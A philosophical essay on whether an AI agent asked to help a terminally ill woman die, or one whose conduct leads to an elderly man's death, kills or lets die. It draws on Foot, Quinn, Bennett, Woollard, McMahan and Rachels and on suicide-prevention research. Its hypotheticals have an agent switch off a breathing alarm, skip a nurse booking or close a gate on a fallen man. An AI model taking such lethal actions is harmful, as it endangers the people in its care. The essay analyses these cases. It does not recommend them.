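# Killing, letting die and helping to die when the one asked is an AI agent

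## The request and the possible responses

Moral philosophers and lawyers distinguish killing a person from letting a person die, and most legal systems treat killing as much harder to justify. A related distinction is between helping someone end their own life and not preventing them from doing so. Both distinctions were developed with human helpers in mind, mainly doctors, relatives and bystanders. A person who wants help in dying can now also ask an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It is an open question whether either distinction applies to what such a program does, and how developers should make it respond.

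People already bring such matters to AI systems. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that millions of people use chatbots for mental health support, some of them in crisis, and families have alleged, sometimes in lawsuits, that chatbots contributed to suicides. Anyone thinking of suicide can talk to someone at a local crisis line by calling or texting 988 in the United States and Canada, calling 111 in the United Kingdom, or using the directory Find a Helpline elsewhere.

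### Ruth's request

Ruth is sixty-four and has motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses the body and has no cure. She lives where assisted dying is legal. She understands her illness and what she is asking for, nobody is pressuring her, and for seven months she has told her doctor and her family that she wants help to die. She can still make small movements, but she could not end her life alone. She asks the AI agent that handles her mail, appointments and household devices to help her die, but does not say what sort of help she means.

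Her request is sincere, informed and free from pressure. Her wish has been stable over time, and she is able to decide. Prosecutors in England and Wales consider similar factors, and are more likely to bring a case against a helper if the person who died had not reached "a voluntary, clear, settled and informed decision".

Ruth also meets the five conditions that advocates of legal euthanasia typically set, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia*. She is terminally ill; no cure is likely to arrive in time; her illness leaves her with a life she finds unacceptably burdensome; her wish to die is enduring, voluntary and competent; and she cannot end her life without help. Some philosophers think this list is too strict because it excludes people with chronic disease or disability who are not dying. Ruth's case deliberately avoids that dispute and makes the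 patient's side as clear as possible, so the remaining doubt is about the helper.

### Assisted suicide, voluntary euthanasia and withdrawal of treatment

The last act is the final deliberate step after which death follows unless someone intervenes. In assisted suicide, the person performs the last act with another party's help. In voluntary euthanasia, another party performs it at the person's request. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) makes the same distinction in its *Position Statement on Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia* (2025), but its definitions name a medical practitioner as the helper in both cases. Read literally, those definitions would not cover an AI agent that did what the practitioner does. This is one reason to define the two practices by who performs the last act, without restricting who the helper can be.

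Countries differ on who may perform the last act in aid in dying. According to the American Association of Suicidology's 2017 *Statement Clarifying the Distinction Between “Suicide” and “Physician Aid in Dying”*, US states that permit aid in dying require the patient to perform it, as a safeguard against abuse. Canada and most of the European jurisdictions with such laws also let a physician perform it, and a physician usually does.

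UK courts see a fundamental distinction between assisting a suicide and deciding not to continue life-sustaining treatment. If Ruth came to depend on a ventilator, she could refuse to go on with it, and her doctors would have to stop. *Responding to patient requests for assisted dying* (2025), guidance from the British Medical Association (BMA), tells doctors to respect a competent adult's informed refusal even if death results. Every form of assisted dying was illegal in the UK at the time of the guidance, so a British doctor could lawfully stop Ruth's ventilator but could go to prison for helping her die in another way.

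The BMA also quotes a summary of the law that Lord Sumption gave in the UK Supreme Court in 2014. He said that the state may not stop a person of full capacity who has made a settled decision to end their life, but that the person has no right to call on anyone else for help. Even where helping is lawful, the law can let a patient seek help without obliging any particular person to give it. In *Physician-assisted dying*, its policy page on possible legislation, the BMA asks that only doctors who opt in provide assisted dying and that doctors be free to decline for any reason.

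### Six responses

Ruth's agent could respond in at least six ways, listed here from trying to prevent her death to contributing to it most directly.

1. Intervening. The agent acts to prevent the death, for example by alerting Ruth's daughter or an emergency service.
2. Refusing while offering other help. The agent openly declines and offers something else, such as a message to her palliative care team about symptoms that frighten her. The BMA asks much the same of doctors: they should listen, explore what lies behind the wish, explain the lawful options, and not abandon a patient whose request they cannot meet. A bare refusal is also possible, but Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself be a harm.
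3. Staying passive. The agent neither helps nor tries to stop Ruth or alert others. It might change the subject, or simply go on sorting her mail. A refusal at least tells Ruth where she stands, so that she can turn to someone else.
4. Giving lawful information or handling paperwork. The agent explains the law where Ruth lives, finds the application form, fills in her details and books the medical assessments.
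5. Supplying or arranging what is needed. The agent obtains what the death requires, and Ruth performs the last act.
6. Performing the last act. The agent takes the final step itself at Ruth's request, for instance by operating a device that carries it out.

The responses are not ordered by how bad they are. Someone who thinks Ruth has a right to decide may object more strongly to calling the emergency services than to completing the form.

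Supplying what is needed is plainly assisting, which means knowingly contributing to a death that the person brings about by their own last act. Paperwork is harder to classify, as the rules for British doctors show. The BMA advises doctors not to write a medical report specifically to facilitate an assisted suicide abroad. Yet a doctor who receives a formal request from a patient for her own records must hand them over, even if he knows that she will use them for that purpose. The General Medical Council, which regulates the profession, regards handing them over as lawful or too distant from the death to call the doctor's fitness to practise into question. The clinic may receive much the same information either way, but the doctor would be writing the report for the purpose of the death, whereas the patient is entitled to her records anyway.

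Several broader terms apply across the six responses. Doing harm means causing a harm by one's own conduct, and it is called killing when the harm is death. Allowing harm means not preventing a harm that one could have prevented, and it is called letting die when the harm is death. Enabling means removing an obstacle or supplying a condition so that something or someone else can cause a death. If Ruth had lost access to the account that holds her application and the agent had restored her access, the agent would have enabled whatever the application led to.

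Judging whether an outcome harms someone requires a baseline, the situation with which the outcome is compared. Death next week is a terrible harm to Ruth if the baseline is ten healthy years, but it may be no harm if the baseline is the months that her disease has left her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that some philosophers who hold life inviolable deny that anyone can be better off dead.

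When applied to an AI agent, verbs such as "refuse" and "assist" describe the program's output and what happens as a result. Using them leaves open whether the program is responsible for anything.

### What an agent can do that a text-only assistant cannot

A text-only assistant can do less. It can refuse, change the subject, explain the law or draft a letter, but it cannot send the letter. It can intervene only by persuading the person or giving her a number to call. A test prompt in *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to suicidal ideation, reflects this limit by telling the model never to claim that it has contacted or alerted anyone. Companies could add a route to outside help, but as of early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected the user directly to human support.

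An agent has tools it can use to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents and their safety features, describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as working in a hosted virtual computer with its own browser and a command terminal. With a browser, an agent can submit forms, write to a clinic and place orders. It can also operate household or medical devices if the owner has connected them. A program needs tools like these to alert Ruth's daughter, arrange what a death requires or perform the last act.

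The person may not notice where that point lies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* observes that one chat window can cover everything from answering questions to acting autonomously on the web. A user may therefore not foresee that a request will have consequences outside the conversation. Ruth might confide something to the agent and find that it has taken her words as an instruction, or as grounds for calling an ambulance.

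### A settled wish and an acute crisis

Most people who tell a chatbot that they want to die are probably not in Ruth's position. In an acute suicidal crisis, the wish often rises and falls within hours. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults who had thought about suicide in the previous week. Over 42 days they answered more than 20,000 short surveys, some hours apart and some ten minutes apart. States of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent faded faster than desire. A person's current intent predicted their later intent for two to three hours, while current desire predicted later desire for about twenty hours.

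Distress also narrows what a person can consider. In *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons*, a systematic review of safety planning (writing a plan in advance for getting through a crisis), patients described "tunnel vision" and being unable to think of the coping strategies they had prepared. Brüdern, Panitz and colleagues (2026), in *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping*, interviewed twelve people admitted to a psychiatric hospital in an acute crisis. Narrowed thinking limited which strategies they could recall, and their reasons for living and for dying fluctuated. For eleven of the twelve, suicidal thoughts had become a way of managing unbearable feelings. The thoughts brought brief relief but deepened the crisis over time. A wish to die that serves to relieve distress is poor evidence of what the person will want even hours later.

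Assisted dying laws use waiting periods to filter out short-lived wishes to die. The US statutes that the American Association of Suicidology described in 2017 required two oral requests fifteen days apart and a written request witnessed by two people. Fifteen days is more than a hundred times as long as the average episode of suicidal thinking that Coppersmith and colleagues measured.

Persistence is still weaker evidence than it looks. The WHO's *Suicide prevention* states that many suicides happen impulsively in moments of crisis, but the 2019 review *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* says that people who die by suicide have planned for weeks, months or even years. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but if the second is even partly right, a wish to die can last for months and still come from a treatable illness. How long the wish appears to last also depends on how often somebody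 asks about it. Coppersmith and colleagues estimated that severe states of suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours when they used surveys hours apart, but only 1.4 hours when the surveys were ten minutes apart. A person who tells an agent in March and again in June that she wants to die may have wanted to throughout, or may have had two short crises with good months between them.

Experts on suicide prevention disagree about how separate suicide and physician aid in dying are. The 2017 statement listed fifteen differences between them, acknowledged that some cases overlap, and concluded that a lawful assisted death is not a suicide. The philosopher Margaret Battin, who convened the experts behind it, wrote in *Development of the AAS Statement on “Suicide” and “Physician Aid in Dying”* (2019) that it was not a consensus policy and that some contributors did not fully support it. She reads it as implying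 that suicide prevention workers have no professional duty to try to prevent clear, legal cases of aid in dying. The association retired the statement in its *AAS Update on Physician Assisted Death Previous Statement* (2023), but its current page, *Medical Assistance in Dying*, again calls the two different, with an "undetermined amount of overlap".

IASP puts more weight on the overlap, especially when death is not near, and wants everyone who expresses a wish to die to receive the same quality of help, regardless of circumstances. The two positions are closer than they seem in Ruth's case, because a counsellor could offer her everything IASP asks for and, if she declined it, not try to stop her, as Battin suggests.

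### What text leaves out

Readers know from the case description that Ruth's request is sincere. The agent has no such description, and a text-only assistant may have only a single message. Developers and researchers tend to respond to this uncertainty with caution. One prompt in *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), a study of how language models respond to distress, sorts posts into three levels of risk and puts any expressed thought of wanting to die in the highest, "crisis". The model must then briefly direct the person to human help and offer no counselling. Ruth's message would be put at the same level as one from a nineteen-year-old who wants to die after a break-up. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the safety of older chatbot users, includes a moderation policy that counts a stated intention to refuse life-saving medication as self-harm, although competent adults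 in the UK have a legal right to refuse it.

According to Saltz and Leibowicz, clinicians combine what a person says with their circumstances and history, and the strongest predictor, past self-harm and suicide attempts, is one that most AI systems cannot access. Risk can also rise or fall within one conversation. The 2025 review *Suicide Crisis Syndrome* describes a set of diagnostic criteria, centred on frantic hopelessness and a sense of entrapment, that deliberately leave out suicidal thoughts so that the assessment does not depend on what the patient chooses to disclose. A program that reads only text must rely almost entirely on what the person discloses. Someone in crisis can write calmly and sincerely believe that their wish to die is long-standing and settled.

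Better information would not remove the uncertainty, since clinicians cannot reliably predict suicide either. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

There is a reasonable case against treating every such message as a crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that adults are presumed competent and that the burden of proof falls on whoever denies it, although clinical depression, for example, can sometimes meet that burden. A doctor can start from this presumption and test it over several meetings, but a chatbot can't test it from a single message. If the chatbot wrongly presumed that a person in crisis was competent, that person could lose decades of life, which is far worse than Ruth losing time and perhaps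 feeling insulted because it wrongly treated her message as a crisis.

Ruth's agent is somewhat better placed than a chatbot to assess her request, because the access that lets it act also lets it read seven months of letters to her doctor, the application and the dates of her assessments. Those records could show that doctors have found her able to decide, but not whether she still wants this tonight or whether Ruth is the one typing.

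## What separates killing from letting die

Suppose Ruth's request is what it seems to be. Her agent would presumably kill her if it performed the last act, and it would let her die if it went on sorting her mail while her disease took its course. Many other things a household agent can do are harder to classify, such as stopping a task it has done every day, switching off a safeguard, or leaving a process running that it could halt. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how to classify such conduct in humans, largely because most people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

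Ruth's wish to die complicates matters, so it is easier to begin with Daniel, who wants to live. He is eighty-one, lives alone and has failing lungs. An AI agent runs his household, and he could die in three ways that involve the agent.

- Every evening the agent books a nurse for the next day. One evening it makes no booking. Nobody comes, and Daniel dies of an infection that the nurse would have treated.
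- The agent runs an alarm program that follows Daniel's bedside monitor and calls a nurse if his breathing fails. One evening the agent switches the alarm off. His breathing fails that night and he dies.
- The agent sends the command that closes the heavy gate at the end of the drive. A camera then shows that Daniel has fallen in the gateway. The gate will go on closing unless the agent halts it. The agent sends no halt command, and the gate crushes him.

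Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* suggest that the difference between killing and letting die is not simply whether someone acts. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be bad. A donor who phones her attorney to cancel a regular payment may let a starving child die, even though making the call is an action.

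### Starting a harmful sequence or letting one run

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion began the present debate, wrote that it matters whether people die from "a sequence that we originate or one that we allow to continue" (quoted in Woollard, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, 2024). She distinguished four relations a person can have to the sequence of events that ends in harm. A person initiates a sequence by setting it going, and sustains it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. Both are ways of doing harm. A person forbears to prevent a sequence by leaving it alone when they could have stopped it, and enables it by removing an obstacle that held it back. Foot counted both as allowing harm, even though enabling takes an action.

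On this account, the agent that makes no booking lets Daniel die because it refrains from preventing the infection. The agent that switches off the alarm also lets him die, since it only removes an obstacle. Many people will find the second judgment too lenient.

The gate is more complicated. The agent started the sequence, so it kills Daniel. But by the time the camera shows him, the agent has already sent the command, and from then on it only fails to halt the gate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the man who will drink from it in the afternoon. If she keeps quiet, she will have killed him, but her silence is not a second killing. The philosopher Jason Hanna argues that such silence falls somewhere between killing and letting die. She must warn her victim even if she could save five strangers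 from drowning instead, which would be odd if she were merely letting him die. Yet she may not drive over an unconscious bystander to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. If staying silent were simply killing, she ought to kill the bystander rather than the five. By the same reasoning, it would be worse for the agent to fail to halt a gate it had closed itself than one someone else had closed, but not as bad as closing the gate on a man it could already see.

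Warren Quinn raised a difficulty for Foot that bears on the booking. A man usually fires up his aged neighbour's furnace before the fuel runs out. One day he has to rush off to save some friends before he can do this, and the neighbour dies. The man lets his neighbour die, but it is strange to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left. Daniel, too, may have had no infection on the evening the agent didn't make the booking, so there may have been no harmful sequence for the agent to allow. Samuel Rickless replies that there was an earlier threat in the furnace case: the worsening weather and the old man's vulnerability to cold.

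Woollard thinks the distinction depends on whether the sequence that leads to the death is "appropriately independent" of the driver's conduct, not on when it starts. A driver who passes a trapped man lets him die whether the boulder above is already rolling or will start to roll in several hours. She concedes that this leaves Foot's account unfinished. The phrase can't mean causally independent, because when someone allows a harm, the harm usually does depend on what they did.

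### Actions, inactions and a train

Quinn's own account stays closer to the obvious proposal. He separates positive from negative agency by asking whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or an inaction. One contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. Suppose Daniel dies because the agent didn't book a nurse, and it didn't book one because it spent the evening paying his bills. Paying the bills is an action, but it helps to explain his death only by explaining why the agent didn't book a nurse. The agent's most direct contribution is not booking the nurse, which is an inaction, so it lets him die.

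Switching off the alarm is an action that contributes directly to the death, so on Quinn's account the agent kills Daniel. Quinn wrote that "special amendments" might be necessary for some withdrawals of help, but he never explained them.

Quinn made one large exception to the rule that inaction only allows harm. A train is carrying a rescuer to five people in danger when he sees someone on the track. He could stop the train, but then he would reach the five too late, so he lets it run on. Quinn holds that the rescuer kills the person on the track, because he controls the train and wants it to keep going for his own purposes. If he had left it running for some unrelated reason, and would not have minded if another passenger had stopped it, he would only have let the person die.

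Whether the agent kills Daniel with the gate would then depend on why it sends no halt command. It may let the gate keep closing because its instructions are to have the gate shut by nine. If a program can intend anything, this looks like the train case. If the program never evaluates halting the gate as an option, the agent lets Daniel die.

Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, argues that control and intention are neither sufficient nor necessary for doing harm through an object. Someone who could block a rolling log but leaves it alone because he wants it to hit his enemy still only allows the harm. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when her car skids towards a pedestrian does harm, though she doesn't intend it, because people treat a car as an extension of its driver. The second example seems stronger to me, because Quinn could reply to the first that the bystander never really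 had the log under his control.

Jonathan Bennett's more basic objection is that Quinn presupposes what he needs to explain, namely why failing to help is not an action. People easily recognise the difference in one another, but it is less obvious in software. A program that makes no booking may have read the calendar, compared several options and written "no booking needed" in its log. Woollard suggests asking whether the fact about the agent's conduct would still hold if the agent did not exist. Without the agent, it would not be true that it switched off the alarm. It would still be true that it booked no nurse, so the missing booking is an inaction, however much computing went into it.

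### Counting what the agent could have done

In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett tried to distinguish killing from letting die without relying on the notion of an action. He compares two ways a vehicle can go over a cliff. In one, somebody pushes it. In the other, it is already rolling and somebody fails to put a rock in its path. A square can represent all the ways the person could have moved at the crucial moment, including staying still. A line across the square separates the movements after which the vehicle is destroyed from those after which it survives.

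Bennett's test compares the movements a person could have made that would have led to the harm with those that would not. Conduct is positively relevant to a harm, which is roughly doing it, if only a small share of the possible movements would have led to it. Pushing the vehicle fits this description, because almost any other movement would have left the vehicle standing. Conduct is negatively relevant, which is roughly allowing the harm, if nearly all the possible movements would have led to it, as when the person fails to block the vehicle. If neither group of movements is much larger than the other, the test gives no answer.

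Bennett compares how specific the possible movements are, because there are infinitely many and he can't count them. Every movement that would have got the rock into place has near misses that are just as specific, such as the same kick in a slightly different direction, and there are countless other movements besides. He admitted that his measure leaves out conduct that consists in something other than moving, but thought this hardly mattered because such conduct is so small a part of human life. Nearly all of an AI agent's conduct is of this kind.

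The closest thing a program has to movements is its outputs, and these can be near misses too. For example, a booking command with the wrong date won't get Daniel a nurse tomorrow. Suppose that at six in the evening his agent can produce a hundred equally specific outputs. Four of them book the nurse, four tell the booking service that he doesn't need one, one is silence, and the other ninety-one concern his mail and shopping.

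If each visit needs a new booking, ninety-six of the hundred outputs bring no nurse, so an agent that fails to book allows Daniel's death. If four of a hundred outputs would switch off the alarm, switching it off is doing harm, because the other ninety-six would have left it on. For the gate, the result depends on when we count the outputs. When the agent sends the closing command, four outputs in a hundred lead to the death, so the agent does harm. Once the camera has shown Daniel in the gateway, four outputs would halt the gate and ninety-six would not, so from then on the agent only allows him to die.

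These results are sensible enough, but they can change with a setting in another company's software. Suppose the agent sends the booking service the word "no". If the service books a nurse only when somebody asks for one, ninety-six outputs would have left Daniel without a nurse, and by sending "no" the agent allows his death. If the service sends a nurse every day until somebody cancels, only four outputs would have left him without one, and by sending the same word the agent does harm. Daniel dies in both cases, and the setting is the only difference between them.

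Other ways of counting change the result again:

| How the visits work, and how one counts | Share of the possibilities in which no nurse comes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each visit needs a new booking; count outputs | 96 of 100 | Allowing harm |
| Visits continue until cancelled; count outputs | 4 of 100 | Doing harm |
| Visits continue as long as the agent sends anything at all; count outputs | 1 of 100 | Doing harm, by silence |
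| Each visit needs a new booking; weight outputs by their probability | 5 per cent | Doing harm |
| Each visit needs a new booking; count only "book" and "do not book" | 1 of 2 | No answer |

The row on silence is a software version of the best-known objection to Bennett. In Quinn's example, Henry sits in a room full of floating dust. If he stays perfectly still, dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. If he moves at all, Bill lives. Nearly everyone thinks that Henry lets Bill die by sitting still, but on Bennett's account his stillness counts as doing harm. Bennett accepted that result. He argued that people have learned to associate stillness with allowing because staying still is so rarely the only way to bring something about. He also gave a case in which keeping still does look like killing, where a man finds himself sitting on another person's chest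 and she will suffocate unless he moves.

Bennett wrote that it "takes work" to set up a case like Henry's, but it is easy in software, because many online services end a session when they have received no input for a while. An agent that let Daniel's care account expire by sending no input would be in Henry's position.

The weighted row accounts for the fact that a trained program produces some outputs more often than others. I assume this one is reliable, with a 95 per cent chance of producing one of the four outputs that book the nurse. The outputs that leave Daniel without a nurse share the remaining 5 per cent, so failing to book becomes doing harm. Oddly, this means that the same single lapse counts as doing harm if the agent is reliable but as allowing harm if it is unreliable. Bennett considered probability and difficulty as alternatives to specificity, but couldn't make either work.

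Bennett was also drawn to counting decisions, as in the last row. In one of his examples, a man's lawsuit deprives a poor village of a thousand dollars. In another, the man's accountant is about to give the village a thousand dollars of the man's money by mistake, and the man tells him not to. In a third, the man gives nothing. Cancelling the gift seems much more like giving nothing than like suing, but Bennett's measure groups it with the lawsuit because it takes a specific movement. The measure would avoid this if it counted what the man could do with his money instead of how he could move. Bennett thought that such a count was tailored to these examples, and he saw no way to generalise it.

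Alan Donagan proposed a simpler test, and Bennett came to think the truth was shared between it and his own. Donagan asks whether the harm would have come about if the person had not exercised their agency at all, for instance because they were asleep. If so, the person allowed it. To apply this test to Daniel's agent, we have to decide what the program does when it isn't exercising agency. If it has crashed, it books no nurse, so failing to book is allowing harm. If it is running its usual evening routine, it books one, so failing to book departs from the routine and counts as doing harm. Bennett describes a similar human case, in which a man suppresses a spasm that would have kicked the rock into the vehicle's path. On Donagan's test, the man makes the vehicle crash by keeping still.

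Backups are a problem for both tests. In a case by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died whatever Sassan did, with few exceptions, so by Bennett's test Sassan merely allows the death. Bennett replied that Sassan at least affected when Victor died, but that isn't so if the second assassin's bullet would have killed Victor at the same instant. Suppose that a second copy of Daniel's agent, with the same instructions, would have switched off the alarm if the first copy had not. Then nearly all of the first copy's possible outputs lead to Daniel's death, and switching off the alarm counts as allowing it. This is a serious defect, since operators can run many copies of the same program. Woollard attributes it to the assumption that a person's conduct must make the difference to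 whether the harm occurs.

### An unbroken chain of facts

In her own account, Woollard returns to Foot's sequences and tries to say when someone's conduct is part of one. A person does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from their conduct to the harm. A fact is substantial if it can be a link in such a chain, rather than merely a condition for it. Positive facts are substantial. A negative fact normally isn't, but it can be if it goes against something people take for granted or concerns the absence of a barrier that belongs to the victim.

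In both of her main cases, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches the hospital soon. In Push, a boulder blocks the road, and he can only get past in time by pushing it down a slope where Victor is trapped. He pushes it, and Victor dies. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late, so he drives on and Victor dies.

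In Push, the chain runs as follows:

1. Bob pushes the boulder.
2. The boulder rolls down the slope.
3. The boulder hits Victor and crushes him.

Each of these is a positive fact, and the chain runs from Bob's conduct to Victor's body without a gap. Bob does harm.

In Non-Interpose the boulder also rolls and hits Victor, but those facts do not lead back to Bob, because he never touched it. He is connected to the death only by the fact that his car was not in the boulder's path. That fact is negative, nobody takes it for granted that a car will be there, and the car belongs to Bob. The fact is therefore a condition for Victor's death and not a link in the chain leading to it, so Bob merely allows the death. If Victor had put up his own barrier and Bob had removed it, Bob would have done harm, because the barrier's absence, though still a negative fact, would be a fact about something that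 belonged to Victor.

The gate case works like Push. The agent sends the command, the gate moves, and the gate hits Daniel. The booking case looks more like Non-Interpose, since only the absence of a booking connects the agent to the death. Daniel may take the bookings for granted after two years of getting one every night, but for Woollard habit alone is evidently not enough to make the missing one substantial. She counts Quinn's helpful neighbour as letting the old man die, even though the neighbour usually filled the furnace. The case would be harder if a company had guaranteed the visits.

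Whether switching off the alarm does harm or allows it depends on whose alarm it is. If the program runs on the developer's servers as a free extra, the missing barrier belongs to the developer, and switching off the alarm allows Daniel to die. If Daniel bought the program and it runs on his own computer, the barrier is his, and switching it off does him harm. Woollard also counts things that an authorised third party has allocated to the victim's use, which would cover an alarm that a health service had assigned to him. The agent presumably owns nothing, so the phrase "an alarm that it runs itself" does not establish whose alarm it is.

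### Taking back help

Ownership and provision also matter in the most familiar medical case, where a ventilator is keeping a patient alive. In one version, a doctor switches it off with official sanction. In the other, the patient's enemy sneaks into the hospital and switches it off. On the usual reading of Foot, both only allow the death, because both remove an obstacle to it. On Quinn's account, without his missing amendments, both kill. Jeff McMahan disagrees with both answers and thinks the doctor lets the patient die while the enemy kills him.

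McMahan distinguishes killing from letting die by three features of the help being removed: whether the person who removes it also provided it, whether it needs more from the provider to continue, and whether it has begun to work. Removing help counts as letting die if the remover provided it and it either needs more from the provider or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, removing it is killing. The doctor lets the patient die because she provided the ventilator, or acts for the hospital that did, and the machine needs continuing support. The enemy, who provided nothing, kills the patient. In *The Morality of Assisting Others to Die*, McMahan writes that a physician who removes a machine that she provided has "merely stopped saving" the patient.

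Two more of McMahan's cases, retold by the Prindle Institute (2017), show why it matters whether help keeps working without the helper. A Dutch boy plugs a hole in a dyke with his finger, and eventually pulls it out and goes home to eat. Many people drown, but he lets them die rather than killing them, because his protection lasted only as long as he stood there. A factory worker seals a cracked pipe that would have leaked poisonous gas, and comes back a year later to remove the seal. By McMahan's criterion he kills the people inside, because the seal he provided had been working for a year without him.

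The nightly bookings are like the boy's finger because Daniel needs a new booking every day, so an agent that stops making them lets him die. In the gate case, the agent has no help to withdraw. McMahan also considers someone who infects a man, keeps him alive for a while and then disconnects him. Disconnecting him lets him die, but it allows the earlier infecting to become a killing. In much the same way, when the agent fails to halt the gate after commanding it to close, it allows that command to become a killing.

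The alarm is another hard case. Like the seal on the pipe, it runs without attention once it has started. But Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, point out that McMahan does not count help as self-sustaining if it keeps drawing on the provider's resources, even if it needs no further action. An alarm on the developer's servers continuously uses the developer's computing power. It is also unclear whether the alarm is operative, because it has monitored Daniel's readings all along but has never gone off or saved him from anything. If the developer provided the alarm and the agent acts for the developer, switching it off probably counts as letting die. If Daniel provided it, the agent is closer to the enemy in the hospital.

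Rickless thinks that McMahan's examples work only because the enemy is malicious. In another of McMahan's pairs, someone removes a safety net from under a person who has jumped from a burning building. Rickless argues that a passer-by who moved the net to save five others would merely allow the death, even though the net was not his. Woollard answers with a pair of cases in which a man has the same motive, to save his wife. He allows the jumper to die if he moves his own net, but does harm if he takes a net that belongs to the jumper. I find the contrast convincing, but Woollard admits that it does not remove all the discomfort. Many people would call it murder if the man took back his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat.

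Persson and Savulescu have a more basic objection to McMahan's account. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan set out to find empirical criteria for the two concepts, but his criteria depend on which resources properly belong to whom, and that is partly a moral matter. If a withdrawal counts as letting die because the provider was entitled to make it, one can't then use that classification to argue that it was permissible. Persson and Savulescu prefer a test close to Donagan's, on which a person lets something happen if it would have happened even if they had made no decision. On this test, the doctor who switches off a working ventilator causes the death, just as the enemy does. Persson and Savulescu do not conclude that the doctor acts wrongly, since they deny that killing is in itself harder to justify than letting die. An agent that switches off a running alarm also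 causes Daniel's death on their test, whoever owns the alarm.

Their objection seems right about McMahan's stated aim. It would also apply to Woollard's account, but it is less serious there because she explicitly bases the importance of the distinction on what it takes for a person's body and possessions to belong to them. Other philosophers avoid the choice by treating the removal of barriers as a separate category. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling, and hold that people must bear greater burdens to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and greater burdens still to avoid doing it. On that view, switching off the alarm is worse than making no booking but not as bad as closing the gate on Daniel.

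If Ruth came to depend on a ventilator and asked her agent to switch it off because she could not, the agent would be a third party, since unlike the doctor it would not have provided the machine. McMahan says that a third party who removes life support kills. But he adds that someone who does so at the patient's request, as the enemy does not, might be exercising the patient's own agency for him, and would then "perhaps" only allow him to die. If that is right, Ruth's request could change what her agent does from killing her to letting her die, even though it would send the ventilator the same command either way.

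## Whether the difference matters when the person asks to die

Whether Ruth's agent would kill her or let her die matters only if one is harder to justify than the other. Most people think killing Daniel, who wanted to live, would be harder to justify than letting him die. But Ruth asks to die, so the reasons against killing Daniel may not apply to her.

### Rachels's three arguments

In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but accepted that a patient or the family could decide to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. James Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) gave three arguments against treating the two so differently.

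Rachels's first argument begins with a man who has incurable throat cancer. He will die within days, his doctors can no longer control the pain, and he asks for an end to it. The association's policy lets his doctor stop treatment, because it would be wrong to prolong his suffering needlessly. But the man may then die slowly, and suffer more than if the doctor ended his life directly. Rachels argued that once the doctor has decided not to prolong the man's life, the reason for stopping treatment is an even better reason for killing him.

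In his second argument, Rachels said the rule that doctors may let a patient die but must never kill leads to decisions made on irrelevant grounds. In the 1970s parents and doctors sometimes let a newborn with Down's syndrome die of a blocked intestine that a simple operation would have cleared. They did so because of the syndrome, yet a baby with the same syndrome and a healthy intestine lived. Whatever one thinks of letting such babies die, Rachels said, it is absurd for the decision to depend on the intestine.

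The third argument tries to separate killing from everything that usually accompanies it. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath. Jones has the same motive and the same plan, but as he enters the bathroom the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under, and the child drowns without his help. The argument runs as follows:

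1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Jones behaves no better than Smith.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones would have behaved better.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Rachels concluded that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who kills a patient for humane reasons. He argued that people tend to disagree because most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the cases they hear about of letting someone die involve doctors with good motives. In his view, they therefore think killing is worse in itself, when the difference is really in the motives.

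Philosophers have attacked all three premises, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their replies. Scott Hill denies that the cases are properly matched, since Jones could have killed the child or let him die, while Smith had no chance to let him die. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and kills him instead of leaving him to drown. He thinks this man is worse than both Smith and Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But the man may seem worse only because he goes out of his way to kill. Frances Kamm doubts the second premise. She imagines that killing the culprit could bring the child back to life, and thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones.

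The third premise is the weakest. It assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases. Shelly Kagan traces this to the idea that the moral status of an act is a sum, to which each factor contributes separately. But factors may combine in other ways, such as multiplying, in which case changing one makes no difference when another is zero. The distinction between killing and letting die could therefore matter a great deal in Daniel's case and not at all in Ruth's, and a single matched pair can't show that killing is always equivalent to letting die or always worse.

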